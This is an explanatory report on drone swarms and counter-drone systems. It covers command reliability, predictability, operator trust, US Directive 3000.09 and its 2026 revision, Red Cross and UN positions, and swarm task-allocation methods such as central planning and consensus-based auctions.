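# Drone swarms and counter-drone systems: command reliability, predictability and operator trust

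## What drone swarms and counter-drone systems are, and the words used to judge them

A drone is a vehicle, usually an aircraft, with no crew on board. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another and receive tasks from an operator as a group. A counter-drone system combines sensors, software and effectors (jammers, guns, lasers, missiles or interceptor drones) to detect, track, identify and stop drones. Armed forces abbreviate this work as C-UAS, for counter-uncrewed aircraft systems.

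Both technologies give software some decisions that people used to make. A large swarm has more drones than one person can steer, and a counter-drone crew may have only minutes between the first alert and the impact. Armed forces already have weapons that pick their own targets. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), they use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. But the ICRC sees swarms and artificial intelligence as adding to the risk that people lose control over the use of force. Anyone responsible for such a system therefore needs to know whether orders will reach it, whether its behaviour can be predicted, whether records will show what it did, and whether its operators rely on its advice about as much as they should.

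### What makes a group of drones a swarm

There is no agreed definition of a drone swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, define a swarm as robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Some experts they cite would accept two machines as a swarm, while others want at least forty. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, set the minimum at three.

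A group of drones is a swarm only if its members coordinate with one another. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, distinguishes a swarm, whose operator steers the whole group or parts of it, from an ordinary multi-robot system, whose operators control every unit separately. She calls a mass attack without internal coordination a "proto-swarm" at most.

Some famous swarms fail that test. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show, then a record, but an external computer commanded every one of them, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rate the group's own decision-making as zero. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, was a mass attack by separate drones, with 117 small quadcopters launched from trucks parked near Russian air bases. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, the drones had some vision-based autonomy, but Ukrainian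 operators piloted them remotely. Footage of many drones in the air reveals little about whether they are a swarm, because the difference lies in their algorithms.

In 2019 Verbruggen expected operational military swarms to be a few decades off. That forecast now looks wrong. The Wall Street Journal has since reported, according to The Cipher Brief, that Ukrainian units had used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times in combat, with three to eight drones at a time. These groups were far smaller than Intel's light show of 1,218 drones, but they were closer to a swarm.

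### Central and distributed control

Under central control, one node gathers information from the whole group and sends commands to each drone. Distributed control, which many authors call decentralised, has no such node. Each drone runs its own copy of the rules and acts on what it senses nearby and what its neighbours transmit.

Verbruggen divides both centralised and distributed swarms into two types. A centralised swarm may have a single leader that commands every unit, or several layers of leaders that pass tasks down. In a distributed swarm, the units may decide jointly, by voting or through a kind of auction used for task allocation (dividing up the work). Alternatively, coordination may emerge from each drone responding to those around it, as in a flock of birds. Many roboticists would use the word "swarm" only for distributed systems.

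Central control makes a swarm's behaviour easier to plan in advance, but commands spread slowly and the swarm is vulnerable if it loses its leader. Distributed control needs less bandwidth and has no single point of failure, but each unit acts on local information. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out group behaviour from the rules that individual units follow.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich of the German Aerospace Center rate the options for missions in which failure would have very serious consequences. Their hybrid design uses central mission planning and leaves low-level behaviour to the drones.

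| Quality | Central | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | High | Medium | High |
| Fault tolerance | Medium | High | High |
| Predictability | High | Low | Medium |
| Ease of human involvement | High | Low | Low |
| Adaptability | High | Low | High |
| Robustness of communication | Medium | High | High |

Their own ratings contradict their conclusion that central control beats the alternatives on every measure. Central control comes last on fault tolerance and communication, and even those "medium" scores assume backup command nodes and a mesh network with several paths for each message. The ratings also summarise trends in other people's studies and include no new measurements. Still, they find that the swarms that best survive broken links are also the hardest for people to predict, which fits what Verbruggen had argued seven years earlier.

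### The counter-drone sequence

Defenders follow a fixed series of steps. The process usually takes minutes, according to *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security.

Detecting a drone is the first step in stopping it, and often the hardest. Small drones are slower and smaller than piloted aircraft, and engineers designed most existing air-defence radars to find fast, high-flying jets. Radar can follow several targets at long range, but its radio emissions reveal its position. Cameras, microphones and radio receivers emit nothing, but they usually locate drones less precisely. Ukraine uses microphones on mobile-phone towers to listen for the engines of Shahed attack drones. Because every type of sensor has weaknesses, defenders combine several.

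The next step is tracking, in which software combines successive sensor readings into a running estimate of one object's position and motion, called a track. An error in the track carries through to every later step.

The National Academies' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018) uses "identification" to mean determining a small drone's make and model, for instance a DJI Phantom. Judging whether the drone is hostile is a further step, for which an operator needs intelligence reports and knowledge of where friendly drones are flying.

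The crew or the software then decides whether to act and which effector to use. Using the effector against the target is called the engagement, and it need not involve an explosion. A Pentagon task force's July 2026 handbook puts denying and disrupting a drone's mission ahead of destroying the drone, and treats shooting it down as a last resort, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*.

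The last step is assessment, which determines whether the engagement worked and whether the target needs a second one. This step is easy to neglect. On October 17, 2023, two attack drones flew at al-Asad Airbase in Iraq. US forces shot one down and damaged the other, but the damaged drone still got through and injured several American troops, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell.

### Contested conditions

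All of this is harder in contested conditions, where an adversary jams links, disrupts satellite navigation, deceives sensors or destroys members of the group. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. A drone without satellite navigation may have a poor estimate of its own position, which makes it hard to search an assigned area. Deceived sensors produce false tracks or miss real objects. The plan an operator approved may no longer suit a swarm that has lost a third of its members.

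These conditions leave more decisions to the machine for two reasons. First, a person can decide only if a two-way link connects them to the drone. If the link fails, the drone follows its lost-link behaviour, which is whatever someone set it to do in that case. Second, even with a perfect link, the machine may act faster than anyone can intervene. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites air-defence systems that shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could switch them off.

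The push can be resisted. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli explain that drones can coordinate without radio by observing one another, as fish do, or by following a rehearsed plan. A lost-link setting can also send a drone home. Somebody chooses that setting in advance, so when the link breaks, a human has still made the decision, but earlier and with less information.

### Approval mode and veto mode

In approval mode the machine acts only after an operator approves each engagement, while in veto mode it acts unless an operator stops it in time. Much of the literature uses "human in the loop" for approval and "human on the loop" for veto, but different disciplines use these phrases in conflicting ways. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws the distinction more clearly by comparing approval to a gate that stays shut until somebody opens it, and a veto to a switch on a process that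 is already running. An influential older scale of automation places the two at adjacent levels, treating veto as slightly more automated than approval. Baum and Laux object that the operator's role changes in kind between those levels.

If the operator does not respond, a system in approval mode does not engage, so an attacking drone may get through. A system in veto mode goes ahead with the engagement, which could harm the crew if the object is a friendly aircraft. Choosing a mode therefore largely means choosing which error to risk when the operator is busy, confused or cut off.

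Neither approval nor veto guarantees that anyone exercises judgement. An approval still counts if the operator gives it out of habit. According to the ICRC, a veto is useful only if the operator understands the situation, has enough time to intervene and has a working means of doing so. Baum and Laux do not count a person as a real-time supervisor when the machine acts too fast for this, as a car's emergency braking does. People can then control the system only in advance, by limiting what it may do.

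One system can also combine the modes, so we have to ask exactly what the operator approves. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an operator who chooses the target and authorises the swarm as a whole to attack it. The drones then determine among themselves which of them will attack. Because the operator still approves the attack, though not which drones carry it out, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich's view that approval is virtually impossible under distributed control seems too strong.

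A weapon's mode also affects whether it counts as autonomous. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and the official US definition is similar. A weapon in veto mode can meet that description even with a supervisor watching.

### The words for judging a system

Policy debates tend to blur the qualities people want from these machines. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, finds that the word "transparency" is used to cover explainability, understandability, predictability and reliability. A hypothetical counter-drone system helps show how these differ. It guards an airfield by the sea, labels each approaching object as a drone or a bird, and gets 95 out of 100 labels right in trials.

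That figure describes its reliability, or how consistently it works as intended. Command reliability, by contrast, is the probability that an order reaches the right machines in time and that they carry it out as intended. The airfield system could label objects very well and still miss an order to cease fire because its link was jammed.

Predictability is how well a trained person can say in advance what the system will do in given conditions. A system that mislabels five objects in every 100 is more predictable if the mislabeled objects are always gulls coming in at dusk, because the crew can post a lookout then. If every object had a 5% chance of a wrong label at any hour, the average error rate would be the same, but the crew would not know when to post a lookout.

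*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that separates the two cases. Testers run each task many times, compute (2*p* − 1)² from its success rate *p*, and average the results over all tasks. The system fooled by gulls has a *p* of either 1 or 0 on every object, so it scores 1. The random one has a *p* of 0.95 on every object, so it scores 0.9² = 0.81. The measure was devised for software agents and the paper's tests left out hostile attacks, so the idea transfers to drones better than the results do. Even a perfect score does not show that people can foresee the failures, because the system might mislabel the same five objects every time without anyone knowing what they have in common.

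Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one part of reliability, and call software predictable when its stated confidence matches its actual success. The ICRC treats predictability and reliability as separate properties, which suits weapons better. It distinguishes knowing how a system works from knowing what will happen when someone uses it. Its example is the anti-personnel landmine, which is reliable if it goes off every time something heavy enough presses on it. Its mechanism is well understood, but the person who lays it doesn't know who will step on it or when.

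Understandability is about why a system does what it does. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) describes the common view that an AI system should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. If the airfield crew have learned that gulls at dusk fool the system but have no idea why, the system is predictable, at least in that respect, but still hard to understand.

A system is auditable if its records let an outsider reconstruct what it did, what information it used and under whose authority it acted. If the airfield system stores every sensor reading, label and keystroke, an investigator can establish who approved an engagement and what the screen showed, even if nobody can explain why the software assigned a label. Software that reaches its answer by different steps each time is harder to audit.

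The last two terms, trust and reliance, concern the operator. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, what the operator does with the machine's advice. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and lack of time. An airfield operator who has little trust in the system may still follow its advice because she has ten seconds to decide and no other information. A questionnaire about her trust would not show how heavily she relies on the system.

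People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after a faulty navigation system let it drift off course for 24 hours and the crew did not intervene. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. Automation bias is a form of over-reliance in which people accept a machine's advice, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) examines reliance case by case, according to whether the person was right to take the advice. At the airfield, appropriate reliance would mean accepting the 95 good labels and overruling the five bad ones, which an operator can do only if she can tell them apart.

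## Deciding which decisions the machine may take

Before an operator uses a machine, someone has already decided what it may do without her. In the United States, officials make that decision under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Human Rights Watch, which otherwise criticizes the directive, wrote in a 2023 review that the original was the first public policy of its kind to go into such detail. The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), sorts weapons by how much of the targeting a person does. A weapon's class and intended use determine who must approve it.

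The directive only establishes when a weapon needs scrutiny beyond the usual tests and legal checks. It does not ban any weapon, although *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) describes a widespread belief, inside and outside the Pentagon, that it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects the same mistake in news reports.

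### Three classes of weapon

The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, time its shots and home in by itself, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage.

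A weapon in veto mode is operator-supervised and so counts as autonomous. A weapon in approval mode is semi-autonomous, but that class is wider because it requires only that an operator select the targets beforehand. The operator can select a whole group at once and can do so before launch. An operator who sends twenty drones at one column of vehicles has made one selection for what may be twenty engagements.

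The class also depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones. An Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target. The Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is apparently used as a semi-autonomous one, and the only difference may be a setting and a standing order.

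The directive requires weapons in every class to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define the phrase. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of one weapon. Judgement means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it, so a commander can exercise it hours before an attack. This position is coherent, since a commander who picks the right weapon for an empty stretch of sea has exercised real judgement. But without a minimum level, it is hard to say what would fail to meet the requirement.

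Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026, one told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and said the directive maintains this. The directive contains no such rule. It defines weapons that need no further input from anyone and explains how to get them approved.

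### The senior review and its exemptions

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the development stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the fielding stage.

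At the development stage, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps engagements within the time and area that commanders intend. Test plans must exist, and lawyers must have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, the officials look for demonstrated results, trained operators, a way to notice when conditions have changed, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures later change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them, the weapon goes through both reviews again.

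Most defences against drones can avoid this process. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they select and engage materiel (equipment, as opposed to people). A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Another covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would appear to include a jammer aimed at drones. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if nobody intends to use them in an autonomous mode. Applied to swarms and counter-drone systems, the rules give roughly these results:

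| Weapon and use | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor that homes in on a drone the operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun in veto mode, defending a staffed base from a drone attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| The same gun with nobody supervising | Autonomous | Yes |
| Jammer that acts on drones automatically | Autonomous | No |
| Swarm sent at one formation the operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
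| Swarm told to find and attack any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |

There is a good case for treating base defence differently because the targets are machines, the defended area is small, and a crew facing thirty drones at once may have no time to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch accepts that such an exception may be legitimate, although it calls the exempt weapons semi-autonomous when they are supervised autonomous weapons.

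The exemption, however, covers only certain uses of a weapon. If the seaside airfield from the previous section had a gun in veto mode, the gun would be exempt while it fired at attacking drones. It would need the senior review if the crew let it fire at the people launching the drones, because people are not materiel, or if they moved it to a remote radar station where nobody works. Combatant commanders must make sure that nobody uses an exempt weapon in such ways without approval. The exemption also rests on the assumption that the supervisor can veto an attack in the seconds available.

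Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. Pentagon rules must also require officials to document why a weapon qualifies for exemption, before development and again before fielding.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense may also waive the senior review at the request of any one of the four officials who conduct it. The waiver does not cover the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. Since the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

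Outsiders cannot tell how well any of this works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked again after the rewrite, the Pentagon declined to discuss any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the Pentagon as still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026. The review may have stopped bad weapons, or hardly any weapons may have gone through it. Congress should know more, because a 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

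### The tank formation that scattered

Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover. The definitions do not settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

At launch the swarm was semi-autonomous. The directive lists "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group but expressly excludes a model of tank. But the formation no longer exists, so the drones need another way to tell which tanks the operator meant.

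If a reconnaissance drone has watched the tanks the whole time and sent the swarm a separate track for each, every tank with a track is still one the operator chose, even after the tanks drive apart. It would be odd if an enemy could cancel a selection just by dispersing.

Now suppose nobody was watching. The swarm has only the tank model and the formation's earlier position. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. A swarm that attacks any tank of that model inside the circle is attacking a type of target. Under the directive, that makes it an autonomous weapon that should have gone through the senior review.

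One could answer that if there are no other tanks in the circle, any tank the swarm finds must be one the operator selected. The directive gives this some support, since it treats "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The answer therefore depends largely on what else is in the search area. A missile crew can have a fair idea of this when the flight is short and the field of view is narrow, but a brigade probably cannot over 314 square kilometres of battlefield, particularly if both armies use the same models of tank.

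Delay quickly makes this worse, because the area grows with the square of the time. If the swarm had arrived after 10 minutes, the circle would have covered 79 square kilometres, a quarter as much.

Under the directive, a weapon must stop or get more input from an operator if it cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If the link works, the drones can send back pictures and the operator can choose again; otherwise they should break off. But to follow this rule, a swarm must be able to detect that its orders have lapsed, so somebody must first turn the commander's intention into conditions that software can check, such as an expiry time or a maximum distance from where the formation stood.

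Just Security concludes that letting the swarm hunt for the individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the first target would be accountable for an unlawful attack on a later one. The most defensible reading is probably that a person's selection of the tanks holds only while the swarm keeps tracking them, and that a person must select them again if the swarm loses them and has to find them again.

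### Limits by area, time and target type

A commander who cannot choose each target can still restrict where, when and against what a weapon acts. The 2012 directive required engagements to end within an intended time. The 2023 version added a geographic limit, one of the few changes that Human Rights Watch welcomed.

At the seaside airfield, the crew might allow the gun to fire only over the water and within three kilometres, only at night, and only at objects smaller than a light aircraft. The area limit protects the village behind the runway, the night limit protects the airfield's own drones, which fly during the day, and the size limit protects piloted aircraft.

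These limits depend on reliable information. A geographic limit works only if the weapon has accurate positions for itself and its target, which spoofing can prevent. A limit on target type relies on the same software that misclassifies gulls as drones. A time limit needs little more than a clock, so it is the hardest of the three to disrupt. It is also the crudest, since a weapon can do a lot of harm before its time runs out.

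Under the directive, a drone that chooses which tank to attack is autonomous even if a person has confined it to a small area, because setting a boundary does not count as selecting a target. Yet such a drone, confined to one square kilometre for five minutes, could well be less dangerous than a swarm that launched as semi-autonomous and is now chasing a scattered formation across 300 square kilometres. The directive's classes are based on who chose the target and are a poor guide to how much can go wrong, so an authority needs to set the limits on area and time as carefully as it assigns the class.

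### Whether the software is the weapon

Just Security would keep the Pentagon's three classes but tighten them, above all by specifying how narrowly a target group must be bounded. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want a new definition of autonomy. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, they argue that officials look for autonomy in the drone, while the choice of target is moving into the software that commands it.

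The orchestration layer is software that merges sensor feeds, assigns tasks and keeps track of whose drone is where. Ukraine, which fields around 400 types of drone, uses a system called Delta for this. In a typical strike, a human commander still decides whether to attack, but Bondar and Mande expect that such software will soon select targets and order attacks without an operator.

The choice of target in a counter-drone network could escape review altogether if officials examined each part separately. Suppose that software assigns each incoming drone to a gun, which fires at whatever it is assigned. Officials who examined only the gun would find that it follows orders. If they examined only the software, they might conclude that it was not a weapon and so fell outside the directive, which does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A distributed swarm raises a similar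 problem, because studying one drone would reveal little about how the group chooses targets.

Bondar and Mande would therefore count any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon, whether it is built into a munition or is the software that commands one. They also describe this definition more loosely, as covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. The looser wording would include a program that sorts intelligence reports, even if an analyst reads the reports and an officer picks the target. The narrower wording is more workable, and it may need less of a change than they suggest. The Pentagon's definition already depends on what a system does, and a substantial change to a system's algorithms can already send it back for review.

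They are less consistent about how urgent the problem is. They first write that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. Later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security makes a more cautious claim, that the V2U can "reportedly" select and engage targets by itself.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Just Security also expects weapons to become parts of a connected mesh, which would make any definition that considers one weapon at a time harder to apply. The argument for a modest revision is that the present wording fails in the case of the scattered tanks, and a few sentences about target groups would fix it. The Pentagon needs to fix that wording, but it also needs to settle which part of a system officials should examine, a problem in the counter-drone network that those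 sentences would not solve.

### Human Rights Watch's objections and the Pentagon's replies

Human Rights Watch, in a review written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects mainly that the 2023 directive prohibits nothing. The group would ban weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", as well as autonomous weapons that target people. The directive lets the Pentagon field either kind after a senior review, which the Pentagon can waive. It also covers only the Defense Department, so it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

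Other objections concern the wording, and an unnamed Pentagon official answered several of them at a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023. The rewrite had removed several references to "control". The official said that the word raised questions about how control differs from judgement, and that concentrating on judgement was cleaner. This answer is weak while "appropriate levels" of judgement remains undefined. Critics also feared that replacing "shall" with "will" had weakened the duties. The official had a better answer to this, that the department's style guide forbids "shall", which the review's own footnote confirms.

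Human Rights Watch also objected to the new definition of an "unintended engagement". The old definition covered force that damaged things operators did not mean to target, while the new one covers force used against such things. The group feared that the Pentagon would now ignore unintended harm to bystanders. The official said the aim was to broaden the definition. The text mostly supports the official's account, because the sentence the group quotes also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", a phrase the group's review leaves out.

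The group's complaint about secrecy has held up best. When asked whether any weapon had been through the senior review, the official would not comment on individual systems. Many of the group's other worries would matter less if outsiders could see how the Pentagon applies the rules. A flexible standard can work if a public record of decisions shows what it means in practice, but no such record exists for these rules.

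### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This restored, as a presidential requirement, the idea of control that the Pentagon had trimmed from the directive in 2023.

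Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. The draft would turn the directive's senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, end its engagements and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selects targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses, and could not use AI to decide on a nuclear launch. Despite these limits, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

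A strict reading of some of these requirements would leave little room for weapons that keep selecting targets after their link fails, because a swarm beyond radio range has no supervisor and nobody to take manual control. The bill is vaguer on human judgement. NOTUS notes that it repeats "appropriate levels" without explaining what they would look like. The testing office that would check the weapons also faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

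On June 12 Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with six questions, to be answered by June 26 (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. His most original point was that an adversary might deceive a hastily fielded weapon into hitting friendly troops or local civilians, hoping the host country would then expel American forces. If that is right, a weapon that is easy to fool is dangerous even where nobody is fighting. About a week later Gallego told NOTUS he had received no reply.

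Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official assigned to update the directive in 2022, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the armed forces to want weapons that work. He still thought Congress should legislate the human role in decisions about force. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, expected any policy on AI to be out of date within six months.

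The 90 days ended on September 3. No revised directive had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without announcing it. The secretary must tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so Congress could learn of one before the public does.

The defence bill was also unfinished. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). On December 8 the House Armed Services Committee released what Smith, in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026), called the final version. But the Senate released a version on the same day, and differences remained (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). The House text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization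 Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026) has a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones. The Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

### Recording refusals as a risk

While the directive was pending, Hegseth told officials who approve counter-drone systems to treat delays in handling requests as operational risks. His September 28 memo, described in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), was aimed at slow safety reviews, slow permission to use radio frequencies, and the months it can take to get software cleared for military networks. He wanted that clearance to take days or weeks for tested and validated systems.

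A corrected copy of the guidance followed, dated November 5. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The corrections route completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, and remove a line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel.

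Unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases, and a base waiting a year for a jammer has none if they appear during that time. Recording the risk of delay corrects a common bias towards caution, because officials may be blamed for an accident if they approve a faulty weapon but are not blamed for being slow.

But the new rule may overcorrect. A refusal is now recorded against the official who made it, even if the reason was that the system could not tell a drone from a light aircraft. Vincent reports no matching duty to record the risk of approving too soon. This matters more for counter-drone systems than for most weapons, because so many of them are exempt from the senior review. Their main remaining checks are the ordinary safety and legal reviews, which officials are now under pressure to finish quickly. A fairer record would set out both risks and the reasons for the decision.

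### The UN talks and the Red Cross position

Other governments have spent more than a decade discussing whether to set common limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The talks began informally in 2014, and a formal group of governmental experts has led them since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a few states can hold up an agreement. In 2023 the United Nations set a goal of a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security judged in July 2026 that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their main goals, largely because states still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

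More than 70 countries considered a treaty necessary by 2023, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States has opposed one and prefers voluntary commitments. Its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support, but 58 states had endorsed a looser American declaration on military AI by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants a treaty, and its position differs from the directive most clearly on predictability. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes requiring effective human supervision and limiting the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them.

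The airfield's gun could pass this test, since it fires only at drones, over open water and with a supervisor watching. The swarm hunting for scattered tanks would probably fail it. Officials would have to work out whether the operator's first selection still covered each tank under the directive. Under the Red Cross proposal, they would ask whether the commander could have foreseen what the drones would hit, and she could not, because they had 314 square kilometres to search and no tracks to follow.

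## How a swarm divides its tasks

A commander can predict what a swarm will do only if she knows roughly how it assigns tasks to its drones. Engineers can have tasks assigned by a central planner, an auction among the drones, simple rules that every drone follows, or a policy that a neural network learned in training. With any of these methods, a language model can first turn an operator's words into tasks.

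One example can illustrate most of these methods. Drones A, B and C are looking for a missing fishing boat in three areas of sea, called North, Centre and South. Each drone can search one area before its battery runs low. Its software scores each area from 0 to 100, based on the area's distance from the drone and how well the drone's camera suits the conditions there.

| Drone | North | Centre | South |
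|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 75 | 40 |

A second drone in the same area adds nothing to the team's total.

### A central planner

A central planner collects all nine scores and picks the assignment with the highest total. Here there are only six possible assignments, and the best one sends A to North, C to Centre and B to South, for 90 + 75 + 50 = 215. Ten drones can divide ten areas in more than 3.6 million ways, but the standard Hungarian method finds the best one without trying them all. The problem gets much harder when each drone has to visit several areas, because the order of the visits also matters.

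The commander gets a complete plan that she can read and change before the drones take off. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich add that engineers can build a planner that always gives the same plan for the same inputs, which helps with testing it beforehand and working out afterwards what happened. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* (2025) describes planning software that simulates different combinations of drones, sensors and arrangements to find one that achieves the mission's goals.

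A good plan can look wrong to someone watching only one drone. Drone B has the highest score of the three in Centre, but the planner sends it to South because sending C there instead would give the team a lower total score.

The planner is a single point of failure, and it also depends on up-to-date reports from every drone. If drone C's battery has drained since its last report, the plan is wrong from the start.

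### An auction among the drones

In an auction, the drones divide the work themselves. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents the best-known method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which was designed for fleets of autonomous vehicles and repeats three steps.

1. **Bidding.** Each drone picks the area that adds most to its own score, then the next best, up to a set limit. This ordered list is its bundle. Its bid for an area is the amount that the area adds to its total, and it may add an area only if its bid beats the highest one it has on record.
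2. **Exchanging bids.** Each drone sends its neighbours a table of the highest bid it knows of for every area and which drone made it, along with time stamps that show how fresh the information is.
3. **Resolving conflicts.** A drone that receives a higher bid for one of its areas records the new winner and gives the area up. It also drops every area it added to its bundle afterwards, and then bids again.

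The auction ends when the tables stop changing. Overlaps at the start are normal, because the drones build their bundles without communicating.

In the search for the boat, each bundle holds one area. Suppose that C is flying behind a headland and can exchange messages only with B. In the first round, A bids 90 for North, B bids 80 for Centre and C bids 75 for Centre. When C receives B's higher bid, it gives up Centre. C scores 40 in South and only 20 in North, so it bids 40 for South, where nobody outbids it. A takes North, B takes Centre and C takes South, for a total score of 210.

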